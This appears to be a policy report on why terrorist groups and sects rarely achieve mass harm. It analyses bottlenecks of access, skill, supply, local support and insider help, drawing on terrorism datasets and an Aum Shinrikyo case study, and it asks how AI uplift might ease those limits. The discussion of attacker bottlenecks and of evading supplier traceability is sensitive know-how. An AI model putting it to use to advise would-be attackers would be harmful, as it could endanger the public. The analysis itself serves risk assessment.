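# Why small groups fail to misuse powerful technology: access, supply, local support and insider help

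## Small groups, misuse and what counts as a bottleneck

Terrorist cells, militant sects, conspirators and small rebel bands have often wanted to do great harm or take power, but few have succeeded. Researchers in terrorism studies, arms control and, more recently, AI policy have studied why. Much of the answer is that such groups lack things they need, such as a weapon, the skill to use it, a steady flow of money and recruits, neighbours who keep quiet, or a helper inside a guarded building. A capable AI model might provide some of what a group lacks. A group may also want the most powerful AI systems and be unable to get them.

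The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths*. Very few involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the kinds people fear most. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, a search of the database for 1970 to 2018, found 390 such incidents and 930 deaths. Chemical attacks account for 347 of the incidents and 921 of the deaths, leaving nine deaths from the other types combined. The search excluded ambiguous events, so these counts are probably low. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019), which validates incidents differently, lists 517 events for the shorter span from 1990 to 2017, still a small number. Max Abrahms, in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, found that the 28 groups he studied also rarely achieved their political aims, reaching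 their 42 policy objectives only 7 percent of the time.

These figures are not evidence that anything in particular stopped the groups. Most groups in the database probably never wanted a weapon of mass killing, and some that announced grand political aims may not have pursued them very hard. Identifying what stopped a group requires first knowing what it was trying to do and what it would have needed.

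### Small group, misuse, bottleneck

A small group is a few people up to a few thousand who act without the resources of a state. Groups in this range differ greatly in what they can attempt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts would-be attackers by headcount and structure. The lowest tier is a lone actor or a cluster of up to four people who do everything themselves. Groups of four to twelve have an informal leader, groups of twelve to thirty have defined roles, and groups of thirty to a hundred have a central command. Above a hundred, an organisation can keep its knowledge when individuals leave and can run several projects at once. The middle tiers rest on a classification that an earlier researcher applied to 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database. The top tier lacks this support, and it would include both a militia of three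 thousand and a national weapons laboratory. The definition used here considers a state's resources as well as size because the laboratory has a state behind it.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause serious harm or seize power unlawfully. It excludes accidents, as well as plans that break a rule without risking serious harm or giving anyone unlawful power.

A bottleneck is a requirement that is scarce for the group and without which its plan fails, whatever else it has. Almost every plot needs a telephone, but telephones are not a bottleneck because anyone can buy one. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), for example, uses the word more loosely, to mean a stage of an attack that presents significant hurdles for the attacker and so gives defenders a better chance to disrupt it. An attacker may overcome such a hurdle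 with patience or money, but a group cannot make up for a missing requirement in the strict sense by having more of something else.

### Five limits

Five requirements recur in explanations of why groups failed. Access is the ability to obtain a weapon, material or system. Skill is the ability to make it work. A group can lack skill even when it has the materials, as was partly true of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway. Supply is the continuing flow of weapons, money, recruits and materials that keeps a group going. Local support is help, silence or tolerance from the people among whom the group operates. Insider help comes from a person with authorised access to a guarded site, system or secret, who may assist the group or act alone.

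Access and supply are easy to confuse. A rebel band that has captured rifles and ammunition from a depot, but can't buy more, has had access but has no supply. It can mount a raid or a short campaign, but each fight leaves it weaker because it can't replace what it uses. Another band may have a rich patron abroad who would send arms every month, but if neither the band nor the patron's lorries can cross the border, it has no access and nothing to fight with. Opening one road would greatly improve the second band's position, while another crate of weapons would only let the first fight a little longer.

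*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a real case close to the patron's. A French far-right extremist offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles and explosives. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale proceed under its control and arrested the buyer at the Polish border in May 2016. The buyer had money, and weapons were plentiful in wartime Ukraine, but he lacked a seller who would keep the deal secret.

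Whether access or supply is the bottleneck depends on the plan. Someone planning a single attack needs access but can do without supply, while an insurgency that hopes to hold territory needs deliveries for years.

### Motive and luck

A group can also fail because it never really tried. Kempkey and colleagues model the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of how often groups attempt an attack, how often an attempt succeeds, and how much harm a success does. Motive affects the attempt rate. Bottlenecks mainly affect the success rate and the severity, but they also lower the attempt rate, since a group that expects to fail may never begin. Databases don't record attacks that nobody began, so the record of failed plots understates the effect of bottlenecks.

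Gwern Branwen's essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* collects reasons to doubt that many terrorist groups are trying to win. Groups with identical platforms attack each other more often than the enemy they both profess to hate. Terrorist groups also resist disbanding after steady failure, and even after the grievance that started them has gone. If such groups are not trying to win, better weapons would not bring them closer to their declared aims, and their failure is not evidence of a bottleneck. The argument is about groups with political platforms, so it applies much less to a sect that wants mass death for its own sake.

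Local support is partly a matter of motive. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to local people hold back from indiscriminate killing because they depend on those people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. A group that holds back for this reason lacks the motive for the attack. If it goes ahead anyway and loses its hiding places because the neighbours call the police, the lack of local support is a bottleneck.

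Skill is also linked to motive. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out Holden Karnofsky's argument that there is little or no overlap between the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who would want to use one, and that AI could close this gap by giving the second group the skills of the first. On this view, the skill is common enough in the world but still meets the definition of a bottleneck because it is scarce among people with the motive.

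The remaining explanation is luck, as when a courier's car breaks down or a policeman stops a van over a faulty light and finds the group's materials. One way to tell bad luck from a bottleneck is to ask whether the same group with the same means would probably have succeeded on a second try. One failed weapon may be bad luck, but a group whose weapons fail most of the time lacks skill.

### Steps and routes

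A restaurant makes the logic of bottlenecks easier to see. To open, the owner needs a licence, a cook and a site, and three cooks do not make up for a missing licence. Dul (2016), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, describes a requirement of this kind as a bottleneck: without it failure is certain, and nothing else compensates. He contrasts such requirements with causes that add up. In an additive model,

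Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + …,

a low value of one factor costs something, and a high value of another can win it back. Necessary conditions behave more like a product,

Y = X₁ × X₂ × X₃ …,

in which a single zero makes the whole thing zero. Dul's everyday example is a car with an empty fuel tank, which no improvement to the engine will move.

The owner does need a site, but she does not need the corner shop on the market square. The old bank would do, and so would the unit by the station. Writing 1 for what she has and 0 for what she lacks:

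open = licence × cook × (the largest of corner shop, old bank, station unit)

If the landlord of the corner shop refuses her, she can still get a site as long as one of the other two landlords will rent to her. Having a site is a necessary step, and each particular site is one way to complete it.

This matters to anyone who wants to stop the plan. A town council can stop a restaurant by refusing its licence. If it tries to block the sites instead, it has to block all of them, because the restaurant could open at any site it missed.

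Kempkey and colleagues quote a US National Academies judgement with the same structure. To carry out a nuclear attack, a terrorist organisation would need the complicity of a state, a failure of the state's controls, or the failure of the state itself. Any one of these would be enough, so preventing two of them still leaves the third. Insider help is usually an alternative route too, and Zhang lists an insider position as one of several ways to reach restricted equipment and materials. It becomes a bottleneck only where the guards have closed every other way in, so whether it is one depends on the site.

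### The test and where it misleads

Something was a bottleneck for a failed plan if the group would have succeeded with that one thing added and nothing else changed. Testing access means supposing that the group had the weapon, and testing skill means supposing that it had a competent specialist. For supply, the supposition is that deliveries continued for as long as the plan needed them; for local support, that the neighbours said nothing; and for insider help, that one cooperative employee held the right post. The addition has to be of a realistic size, something that comparable groups have actually had, because almost any group would succeed with an unlimited amount of almost anything.

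If a group would have succeeded had it been given one thing it lacked, that thing was a bottleneck. If it would still have failed, the lack may still have mattered. This test looks for what causal theory, set out formally in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), calls a "but-for" cause, one without which the event would not have happened. A sufficient cause is one that brings the event about in every set of circumstances. Lack of a licence is always a sufficient cause of a restaurant staying shut, but it is a but-for cause only if the owner has everything else she needs. If she has neither a licence nor a cook, getting just one of them will not let her open. Testing each lack separately would therefore suggest that neither mattered, when in fact both did.

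The same problem arises in engineering. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a vehicle that crashes among numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't change the outcome, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. To change the outcome, one must remove either the obstacle the vehicle hits or certain obstacles together.

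So if the answer is no, the next question is whether the group would still have failed without this one thing if it had received everything else. If it would, the missing thing was a bottleneck alongside at least one other. Dul's *Score checklist*, written for people who use his method, requires them to explain why the absence of the condition blocks the outcome and why nothing can substitute for it. Many supposed bottlenecks fail the substitution test because the group could have used something else instead.

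Nobody can rerun history with one thing added, so whether something was a bottleneck has to be judged from indirect signs. Development economists have the same difficulty. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advise governments to find the constraint that binds most tightly, since easing another may achieve almost nothing. For example, removing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little for a country whose real shortage is of investment demand. They also warn that easing one distortion can aggravate another. Similarly, a rush of new recruits could bring informers into an armed group.

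Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, give four signs that a shortage of skills is holding back a country's growth: skilled wages are high, growth picks up when the stock of skills rises, firms go to some trouble to work around the shortage, and the industries that need few skills do best. All four apply to small groups. A group will commit a lot of money, time or people to getting whatever it is short of, and will look for ways around the shortage, perhaps by settling for a cruder weapon. The groups that do best should be those whose plans need little of the scarce thing, and groups that obtain it should do better than those that do not. The last comparison is the least reliable, because a group that wins a state patron or a rare weapon was probably better organised from the start.

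Santos and Hani add that a factor is a bottleneck only when it is scarcer than the others it works with, so easing it makes the next scarcest factor the bottleneck. Kempkey and colleagues reason similarly about AI. They argue that knowledge of how to build a weapon has rarely been the only limit, so even if AI lowers that barrier, the effect on actual attacks depends on whether the material and organisational barriers also fall.

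### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and offer the model as an online service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) includes chips, software and data centres in the term. Training produces the model and takes a great deal of compute, most of it during pre-training, the initial stage in which the model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and it takes far less. Export controls are rules that require a government licence to ship listed goods, such as advanced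 AI chips, to certain countries.

A developer that runs its model as a service can watch how people use it and cut a user off, so a group using the service depends on continued supply. Downloaded weights are more like the cache from the depot, but they don't run out. Zhang stresses that nobody can recall them, since users can copy, alter and share them without the developer seeing. The group still needs computing power to run them.

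Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other sources. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which Bengio and colleagues define as comparisons between people who have the model and a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. These studies apply the bottleneck test to live participants by supplying one thing, holding the rest fixed and seeing what changes, and they can mislead in the same way. Participants who lack both the knowledge a model could give them and the materials it could not will fail with or without the model. The measured uplift will be close to zero, but this result does not show how much the same model would help a group that already has the materials.

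## How often small armed groups have reached their aims

Researchers studying how armed groups end most often start from a list compiled at RAND, an American research organisation. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) listed 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. They counted as a group any non-state organisation with some chain of command that used political violence against non-combatants to frighten a wider audience. They dated a group's start to the first sign that it existed and meant to use violence, and its end to when it disappeared or gave up terrorism.

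By 2006, 244 of the groups were still active. Another 136 had splintered, and their members had joined or founded other groups and fought on. Jones and Libicki left the splintered groups out of their percentages because the terrorism continued. For each of the remaining 268, they chose the main cause of its end. Of these, 114 (43 percent) gave up violence to pursue their goals through peaceful politics. Police and intelligence services ended 107 (40 percent) by arresting or killing key members. Military force ended 20 (7 percent), and 27 (10 percent) stopped because they had achieved their goals.

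The 10 percent success rate depends on which groups are counted. The same 27 victories make up 7 percent of the 404 groups that had ended by 2006, including those that splintered, and 4 percent of all 648 groups. The 4 percent figure is probably too low, since some of the active groups could still win.

### What counted as victory

In this coding, a group won if it got what it wanted and stopped, whether or not its violence contributed to the result. For example, several groups that had fought for an independent Armenia disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had played no part in the collapse. Jones and Libicki judge that terrorism made little or no difference in most of the victories, and name the African National Congress in South Africa as one of the main exceptions.

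But some groups in the politics category gained a good deal. RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, signed a peace agreement in 1992 and won 112 seats in the national assembly two years later. The Colombian group M-19 negotiated a settlement and helped draft a new constitution. The 10 percent figure therefore understates what the groups gained overall, even though it overstates what violence achieved.

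Jones and Libicki also graded aims from narrow to broad: keeping the status quo, changing a policy, gaining territory, replacing a government, building an empire across several countries, and remaking society. No group that wanted an empire or a social revolution won. They explain this mainly by bargaining. A government loses less by changing a policy than by giving up power, and when the stakes can be divided, the two sides have something to trade. Al-Qaeda wanted to replace several governments with a single caliphate, which left nothing to negotiate. However, Jones and Libicki are inconsistent about narrow aims, describing them as easier to achieve in one passage and harder in another, where they use the difficulty to explain why groups with narrow aims turn to peaceful methods.

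Success was more clearly related to size. Groups with more than 10,000 members won more than a quarter of the time, even though about half of them had the fairly broad aim of replacing a government. Groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely won, and nearly two-thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100. Even a 10 percent success rate is therefore too high an estimate for groups of a few hundred people.

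Jones and Libicki compared the groups by giving each a success score. The score started with the square root of the group's lifespan in years, doubled (up to a maximum of 10) if the group was still active. Victory added 10 points, and ending through politics or splintering added 2. Peak size alone accounted for 32 percent of the variation in this score. Adding ideology, breadth of aims, and the host country's income and political freedom raised that only to 34 percent.

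The score mostly measures how long a group survives, though. A group still fighting after 25 years gets 10 points, while one that won after a single year gets 11. Because so few groups won, the score is weak evidence about which aims succeed. Jones and Libicki acknowledge that it also doesn't settle the direction of cause, because a group that lasts longer has more time to recruit.

### Forty-two stated objectives

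Abrahms (2006) asked a narrower question, whether terrorist groups get the policies they demand, and found a success rate of 7 percent. He studied all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He identified 42 objectives from the groups' own statements and compared them with what had happened.

He rated each outcome as a total success, partial success, limited success or no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure. He also credited terrorism with every success, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have caused it, and he didn't penalise groups whose attacks provoked a damaging response.

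Even under these generous rules, only three objectives succeeded. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group, drove multinational peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out in 2000. The Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in Sri Lanka, partly succeeded by winning control of coastal areas in the north and east from 1990. Also counting limited successes raises the rate to 17 percent. For comparison, Abrahms cites a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which scholars generally regard as a weak tool.

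Abrahms found that aims mattered, as Jones and Libicki did, but he thought the choice of target mattered more. All three successes went to groups that attacked soldiers, police and diplomats more often than civilians. He thinks this is because governments judge a group's intentions by its actions. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever it demands, and they refuse to deal with it. Jones and Libicki regard their finding about narrow aims as evidence against this explanation.

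Sorting his 42 objectives by both aim and target helps to see what the two sides are disagreeing about:

| Aim | Groups attacking mainly military and diplomatic targets | Groups attacking mainly civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 3 successes out of 5 | 0 out of 3 |
| Ideology, or destroying a state | 0 out of 7 | 0 out of 18 |
| Other | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 7 |

No group succeeded by attacking soldiers for an ideological aim or by mainly attacking civilians for a territorial one. A territorial aim and a focus on military targets may both be necessary, but the evidence is three successes by two groups. A group that can fight an army usually has more people and weapons than one that can only attack civilians, so its success may come more from its strength than from the message its attacks send.

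Later work has mostly agreed that success is rare. *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that 7 to 13 percent of groups achieved some or all of their aims in three large studies, by Jones and Libicki, Audrey Kurth Cronin and Leonard Weinberg. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because Cronin, like Jones and Libicki, used RAND's records of attacks.

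### Do 90 percent of groups die within a year?

The claim that 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year, often repeated by terrorism researchers, comes from a tentative estimate in a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport. He wrote it before anyone had compiled a worldwide list of groups. If the claim is true, most groups have had little time to achieve anything. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, found that Rapoport had written "perhaps as many as 90 percent", and that in the 2004 edition he applied the estimate only to left-wing groups, a change most scholars who cite him missed.

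Phillips then checked the claim against eight worldwide data sets. The share of groups that lasted a year or less ranged from 25 to 74 percent, averaging 52 percent. In Jones and Libicki's data it was 25 percent. Left-wing groups ended sooner than religious or ethnic ones in the four data sets that recorded ideology, but their first-year failure rate never exceeded 67 percent. Rapoport also estimated that nearly half the groups that survive their first year are gone by the tenth, and this held up better. Phillips checked this estimate in four data sets, where the share was between 35 and 78 percent.

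The rates range from 25 to 74 percent, which is too wide for the lists to be counting the same thing. The three lists with the lowest rates contain about 600 groups each and draw on RAND's records. The three with the highest rates contain more than 2,000 each and come from the Global Terrorism Database. Phillips thinks the shorter lists probably miss small groups that disappeared quickly. The longer lists include drug cartels and may include groups that never existed separately, such as a cell using a new name for one attack.

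The choice of database cannot be the whole explanation, because Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2020) also used the Global Terrorism Database in *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* and counted only 760 groups. The count also depends heavily on how researchers define a group. The 90 percent figure is too high on every list, but nobody can say confidently whether the true figure is closer to a quarter or three-quarters.

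### Groups missing from the lists

The same uncertainty affects the success rates. One of the longer lists that Phillips examined has 2,103 groups for 1970 to 2007, nearly the same period as Jones and Libicki's. If none of the additional groups won, the 27 victories would be about 1 percent of the total. This estimate is rough because some of the extra entries are aliases, but it shows how much the success rate depends on the list used.

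Every list leaves out groups that never carried out an attack, including any that a bottleneck stopped at the start. RAND's database covered only international incidents until 1998, so it is more likely to omit purely domestic groups from earlier decades.

Abrahms's sample has a different gap, because all 28 groups in it were still active after 2001. He defends the State Department's list as a guard against picking famous victories and as fair to the groups, which had been active since 1978 on average, but the sample leaves out any group that had won everything it wanted and disbanded by 2001, or that the police had destroyed. The African National Congress, for example, is absent because it carried out its last attack in 1989. Leaving out these successes and failures shifts the success rate in opposite directions, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. Jones and Libicki's data include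 both kinds of group and still show few victories.

The choice of cases can also make terrorism look effective. Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied suicide attacks from 1980 to 2003, linked six of eleven campaigns to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey. He also objects that Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two victories, although the number of Israeli settlers grew by 167 percent over the period.

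The results also depend on when a data set ends. Of the 45 religious groups in Jones and Libicki's data that had ended by 2006, none had won. In 2021 the Taliban, a religious movement much larger than the groups this report covers, retook Afghanistan.

### Gains short of victory

A group can also gain something without getting its main demand. Abrahms deliberately left out intermediate gains such as publicity and support, which he accepts terrorism often brings. Palestinian attacks in the late 1960s and early 1970s put the Palestinian cause on the international agenda, and the United Nations General Assembly invited Yasser Arafat to speak after Palestinian militants killed eleven Israeli Olympians at Munich in 1972.

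Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness*, argues that survival is a kind of success, because a group has to keep finding recruits and money to survive and can't win anything after it ends. In Jones and Libicki's data, groups that had ended lasted seven years on average, and those that ended in victory lasted almost twelve. This fits his argument, but the same pattern would appear if stronger groups were more likely both to win and to last.

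In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, Abrahms replies that terrorism lowers the odds of a bargain because it strengthens hardliners on the other side. On that view, attacks that win a group attention may also lose it concessions. The two positions are compatible, because groups can be fairly good at surviving and bad at changing what governments do, and the figures mostly support this.

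### From endings to bottlenecks

None of these data sets records what a group was short of. When Jones and Libicki attribute a group's end to policing, the arrests might have begun with a neighbour's tip, which suggests weak local support, or with a clumsy attempt to buy explosives, which suggests trouble with access. Shortages can also contribute to endings they attribute to politics. For example, the FMLN, a left-wing rebel movement in El Salvador, began to lose its foreign assistance when the Soviet Union collapsed, which helped lead it to make peace in January 1992.

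Jones and Libicki use Aum Shinrikyo as their case study of policing. Arrests explain why the sect's campaign stopped after the Tokyo subway attack, but not why its nerve agent killed far fewer people than it might have. Abrahms records that the sect failed to establish a utopian society in Japan, but that failure is even less relevant to what went wrong with the weapon.

Policing was quite effective against groups with fewer than 1,000 members but almost never ended larger ones. Small groups may mostly fail because they can't stay hidden long enough to grow. But size results from money, recruits and local tolerance as well as being a source of strength, so the figures don't show which of these a small group needs most. To separate them, researchers have to record a group's resources as well as how it ended, as RAND did in later studies of 30 and then 71 insurgencies.

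Abrahms's figures also measure only the policy changes a campaign wins, not the damage it does. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, yet he codes its results as three failures and one limited success. A group that wants the damage for its own sake doesn't need any government to give way, so a 7 percent success rate at coercion is a poor guide to its chances. Those depend much more on whether it can get a suitable weapon and make it work.

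## Access to weapons and the skill to use them

A group's chance of getting a weapon depends first on how widely available it is. In *Power to the People* (2019), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin calls a technology closed when scientific, political or military elites can keep it to themselves, and open when private people can buy it, pass it on and find new uses for it. Nuclear weapons are her standard example of a closed technology. Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* gives three reasons why elites could restrict them: they took a lot of capital, they were difficult to develop, and governments kept the details secret. A small group faces all three obstacles, and money would remove only the first.

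### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Dynamite was available to the public almost from the start. Alfred Nobel developed it for mining and construction, and tried to control it through patents and his own factories around the world. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of Cronin's book with her reply, describe how his efforts failed. Imitators produced as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to restrict a product that railways and mines wanted. Armies cared more about long-range artillery and had little use for dynamite, so anarchists and revolutionaries learned to use it in small bombs before any government did. In 1881 the Russian group People's Will used it to kill Tsar Alexander II.

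Cronin's figures on where the bombs went off are some of the best evidence that access mattered. Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, reports that Cronin found 1,291 bombings, the great majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This fits the idea that bombers used what they could get nearby. But the factories probably stood near the mines, railways and industrial cities where many of the bombers lived, so some of this pattern would appear even if every bomber had ordered his dynamite by post.

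It is also hard to tell how much regulation helped. Hammes writes that it reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while the United States, which did not regulate dynamite, had 216 bombings by anarchists and unionists between 1867 and 1934. Stiles (2023), reviewing *Power to the People*, notes that Cronin also considers cooperation between police and intelligence services, mainly in Europe, essential to ending the wave. Because Europe had both, comparing it with the United States can't show how much regulation contributed.

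Soviet leaders at first guarded the AK-47, Mikhail Kalashnikov's assault rifle, as a military secret. They did not send it to North Korea during the Korean War, although they supplied other weapons. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to improve relations with allies and as a kind of currency, because foreigners wanted rifles but not roubles. Within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, and Yugoslavia had copied it without help. Tens of thousands of rifles then reached legal and illegal markets.

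Whether a technology is open or closed can therefore change over time. A government can open a closed technology by sharing it, but closing it again is very hard. One reason nuclear weapons have stayed closed is that no nuclear state has handed out finished bombs the way the Soviet Union handed out rifles.

Cronin also quotes figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55 percent after 1950. She cautions that the Kalashnikov is only part of the reason for the rise. The later period includes the end of the European empires, and many of the rebels had large armies and foreign patrons, so the rise is weak evidence about how much a good rifle helps a group of a few hundred.

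### What violent groups look for

Cronin also lists the properties that make a technology attractive to violent groups. In Hammes's summary, it should be accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. It also helps if the technology works in many settings, combines well with other new technologies, can be used in unexpected ways and has symbolic force. The AK-47 has plenty of symbolic force and appears on the flags of Mozambique and Hezbollah. Howes, in a review for the American Physical Society, quotes two more properties from the list: groups usually buy such a technology off the shelf, and it is not at the cutting edge.

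In the roundtable by Law and colleagues, the political scientist Deborah Avant objects that almost all these properties also make a technology useful to everyone else. Mobile phones and kitchen knives are both cheap, simple, portable and open to unexpected uses. Restricting everything with these properties would restrict a large part of ordinary commerce, and Avant worries that such rules would impede useful innovation. Cronin's reply focuses on Avant's other criticisms, which concern Cronin's choice of cases and the role of states.

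The objection is right if the list is meant to pick out dangerous technologies. It is weaker if the properties are closer to necessary conditions, so that a weapon without most of them rarely spreads among small groups. Cronin has some evidence for this weaker claim, because she also studied firearms and explosives that did not catch on, some of them technically better than the ones that did. Still, two prominent successes and a few failures are a small basis for predicting what groups will adopt next. Ormsbee, also reviewing *Power to the People*, thinks it is a significant leap from dynamite and a rifle, which are lethal by design, to social media, 3D printers and civilian drones. Howes thinks Cronin does not make a strong case that terrorists can carry out the attacks she fears.

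Jennifer Spindel, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that Nobel did not know who was using his dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch. A technology that anyone can buy can still leave a trail back to the buyer, which matters a great deal to a group that needs secrecy.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons with few of the properties on Cronin's list. Its attempt is unusually well documented because Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and wrote to its former leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). The interviews began in 2008, according to Fox News, thirteen years after the sect's last big attack, and the former leaders were describing their own failures and crimes from prison. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reviews the findings and adds earlier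 research. Bleek worked on the early stages of the interview project, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

The sect grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It controlled about two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its money came from followers' donations, yoga classes and health food businesses, according to iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

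Aum Shinrikyo's violence began with the cover-up of an accidental death. In late 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara ordered others to burn the body in secret. The following year members killed the dead man's best friend, who was trying to leave, and then a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, because anyone who left was already implicated. In 1990 the sect spent millions of dollars contesting parliamentary elections and won almost no votes. Asahara had been teaching that an apocalypse was coming and that only his followers would survive it, and after the defeat he set out to cause it.

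The sect had the money to look for weapons almost anywhere. In the former Soviet Union, it bought AK-47s, equipment to make copies of them in Japan, and a surplus military transport helicopter. It also bought land in Australia, hoping to find uranium for a nuclear weapon. Several members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and others were fascinated by the idea of mirrors several miles wide in space. Bleek describes the sect as having a short attention span and little patience with technical problems, both in these purchases and in its biological programme.

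Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. In 1990 members released large amounts of what they had made near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police did not notice. The sect stopped, started again in 1992 with a different agent, and failed again. In 1993 neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, reviewed every allegation about the programme and concluded that each effort had either failed or never existed, although false accounts of the programme had spread widely.

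The chemical programme ran alongside it and eventually replaced it. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, trying to kill the judges in a commercial dispute involving the sect. The judges survived, but eight people living nearby died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. More recent reports count 14 dead, and The World's *30 years since Japan's worst domestic terrorist attack* (2025) explains that 12 people died that day and two later. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

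One anarchist, using an open technology, killed at least 30 people and wounded over 300 with a single bomb on Wall Street in 1920. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) estimates that Aum spent tens of millions of dollars over several years. Its attack in Tokyo, which used a closed technology, injured far more people than the bomb but killed about half as many, even though Asahara's aim was to kill.

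### Why money and degrees were not enough

Aum was larger than the groups this report covers, but only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out its attacks. The other members supplied money and labour. Some staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. The case is therefore a fairly good test of what happens when a small group of plotters has plenty of money.

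The plotters also had scientific and medical qualifications. Seiichi Endo, who headed the biological programme, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. But they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, while a beginner with the same recipe will ruin several loaves before learning to do so. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the interviews, said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo's degrees were in roughly the right subject, but his practical training was with viruses. Danzig thought that chemistry relied less on this feel, provided that the chemist had the right training.

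Aum could afford to hire experienced outsiders, but they would have learned the purpose of the work, so the sect kept the important parts within its leadership. Danzig and colleagues concluded that secrecy protected the programmes but significantly limited the skills available to them, and they expect other groups to face the same trade-off (reprinted in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). The sect's ten thousand members were little help, because the inner circle could ask very few of them for advice.

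Aum Shinrikyo's hierarchy made things worse. Asahara could start and fund a programme overnight, but he gave control to people who were poorly placed to judge whether it was working. His lieutenants often exaggerated their progress to please him. People learn from practice only if they find out when they have failed, and a leader who hears mostly good news won't replace the person in charge.

Money did not help Aum get biological material from a legitimate source either. Collections that supply laboratories existed, and as far as the record shows, nobody had refused to supply the sect. Aum's leaders twice decided against using this route, the easiest one, presumably because investigators could have traced a purchase back to the sect after an attack. They looked for other sources instead, possibly including a contact at Endo's old university.

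Aum feared leaving a paper trail because Asahara's followers expected to survive the apocalypse they were planning, and because they had already killed people whose deaths the police might investigate. A group that expected to die in its attack, or wanted credit for it, would worry less about what investigators found afterwards. The paper trail alone deterred Aum but might not deter such a group, so suppliers also have to check who the customer is before the sale.

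### Difficulty or bungling

Researchers agree that Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed but disagree about how reassuring that is. One explanation is that the task is very hard. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that the requirements must be considerably higher than many had claimed, because a group with impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation failed. The other explanation is that Aum was bad at it. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, studied the sect's other programmes and blamed unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological constraints and a capricious leader. Bleek gives the two explanations about equal weight for the biological programme.

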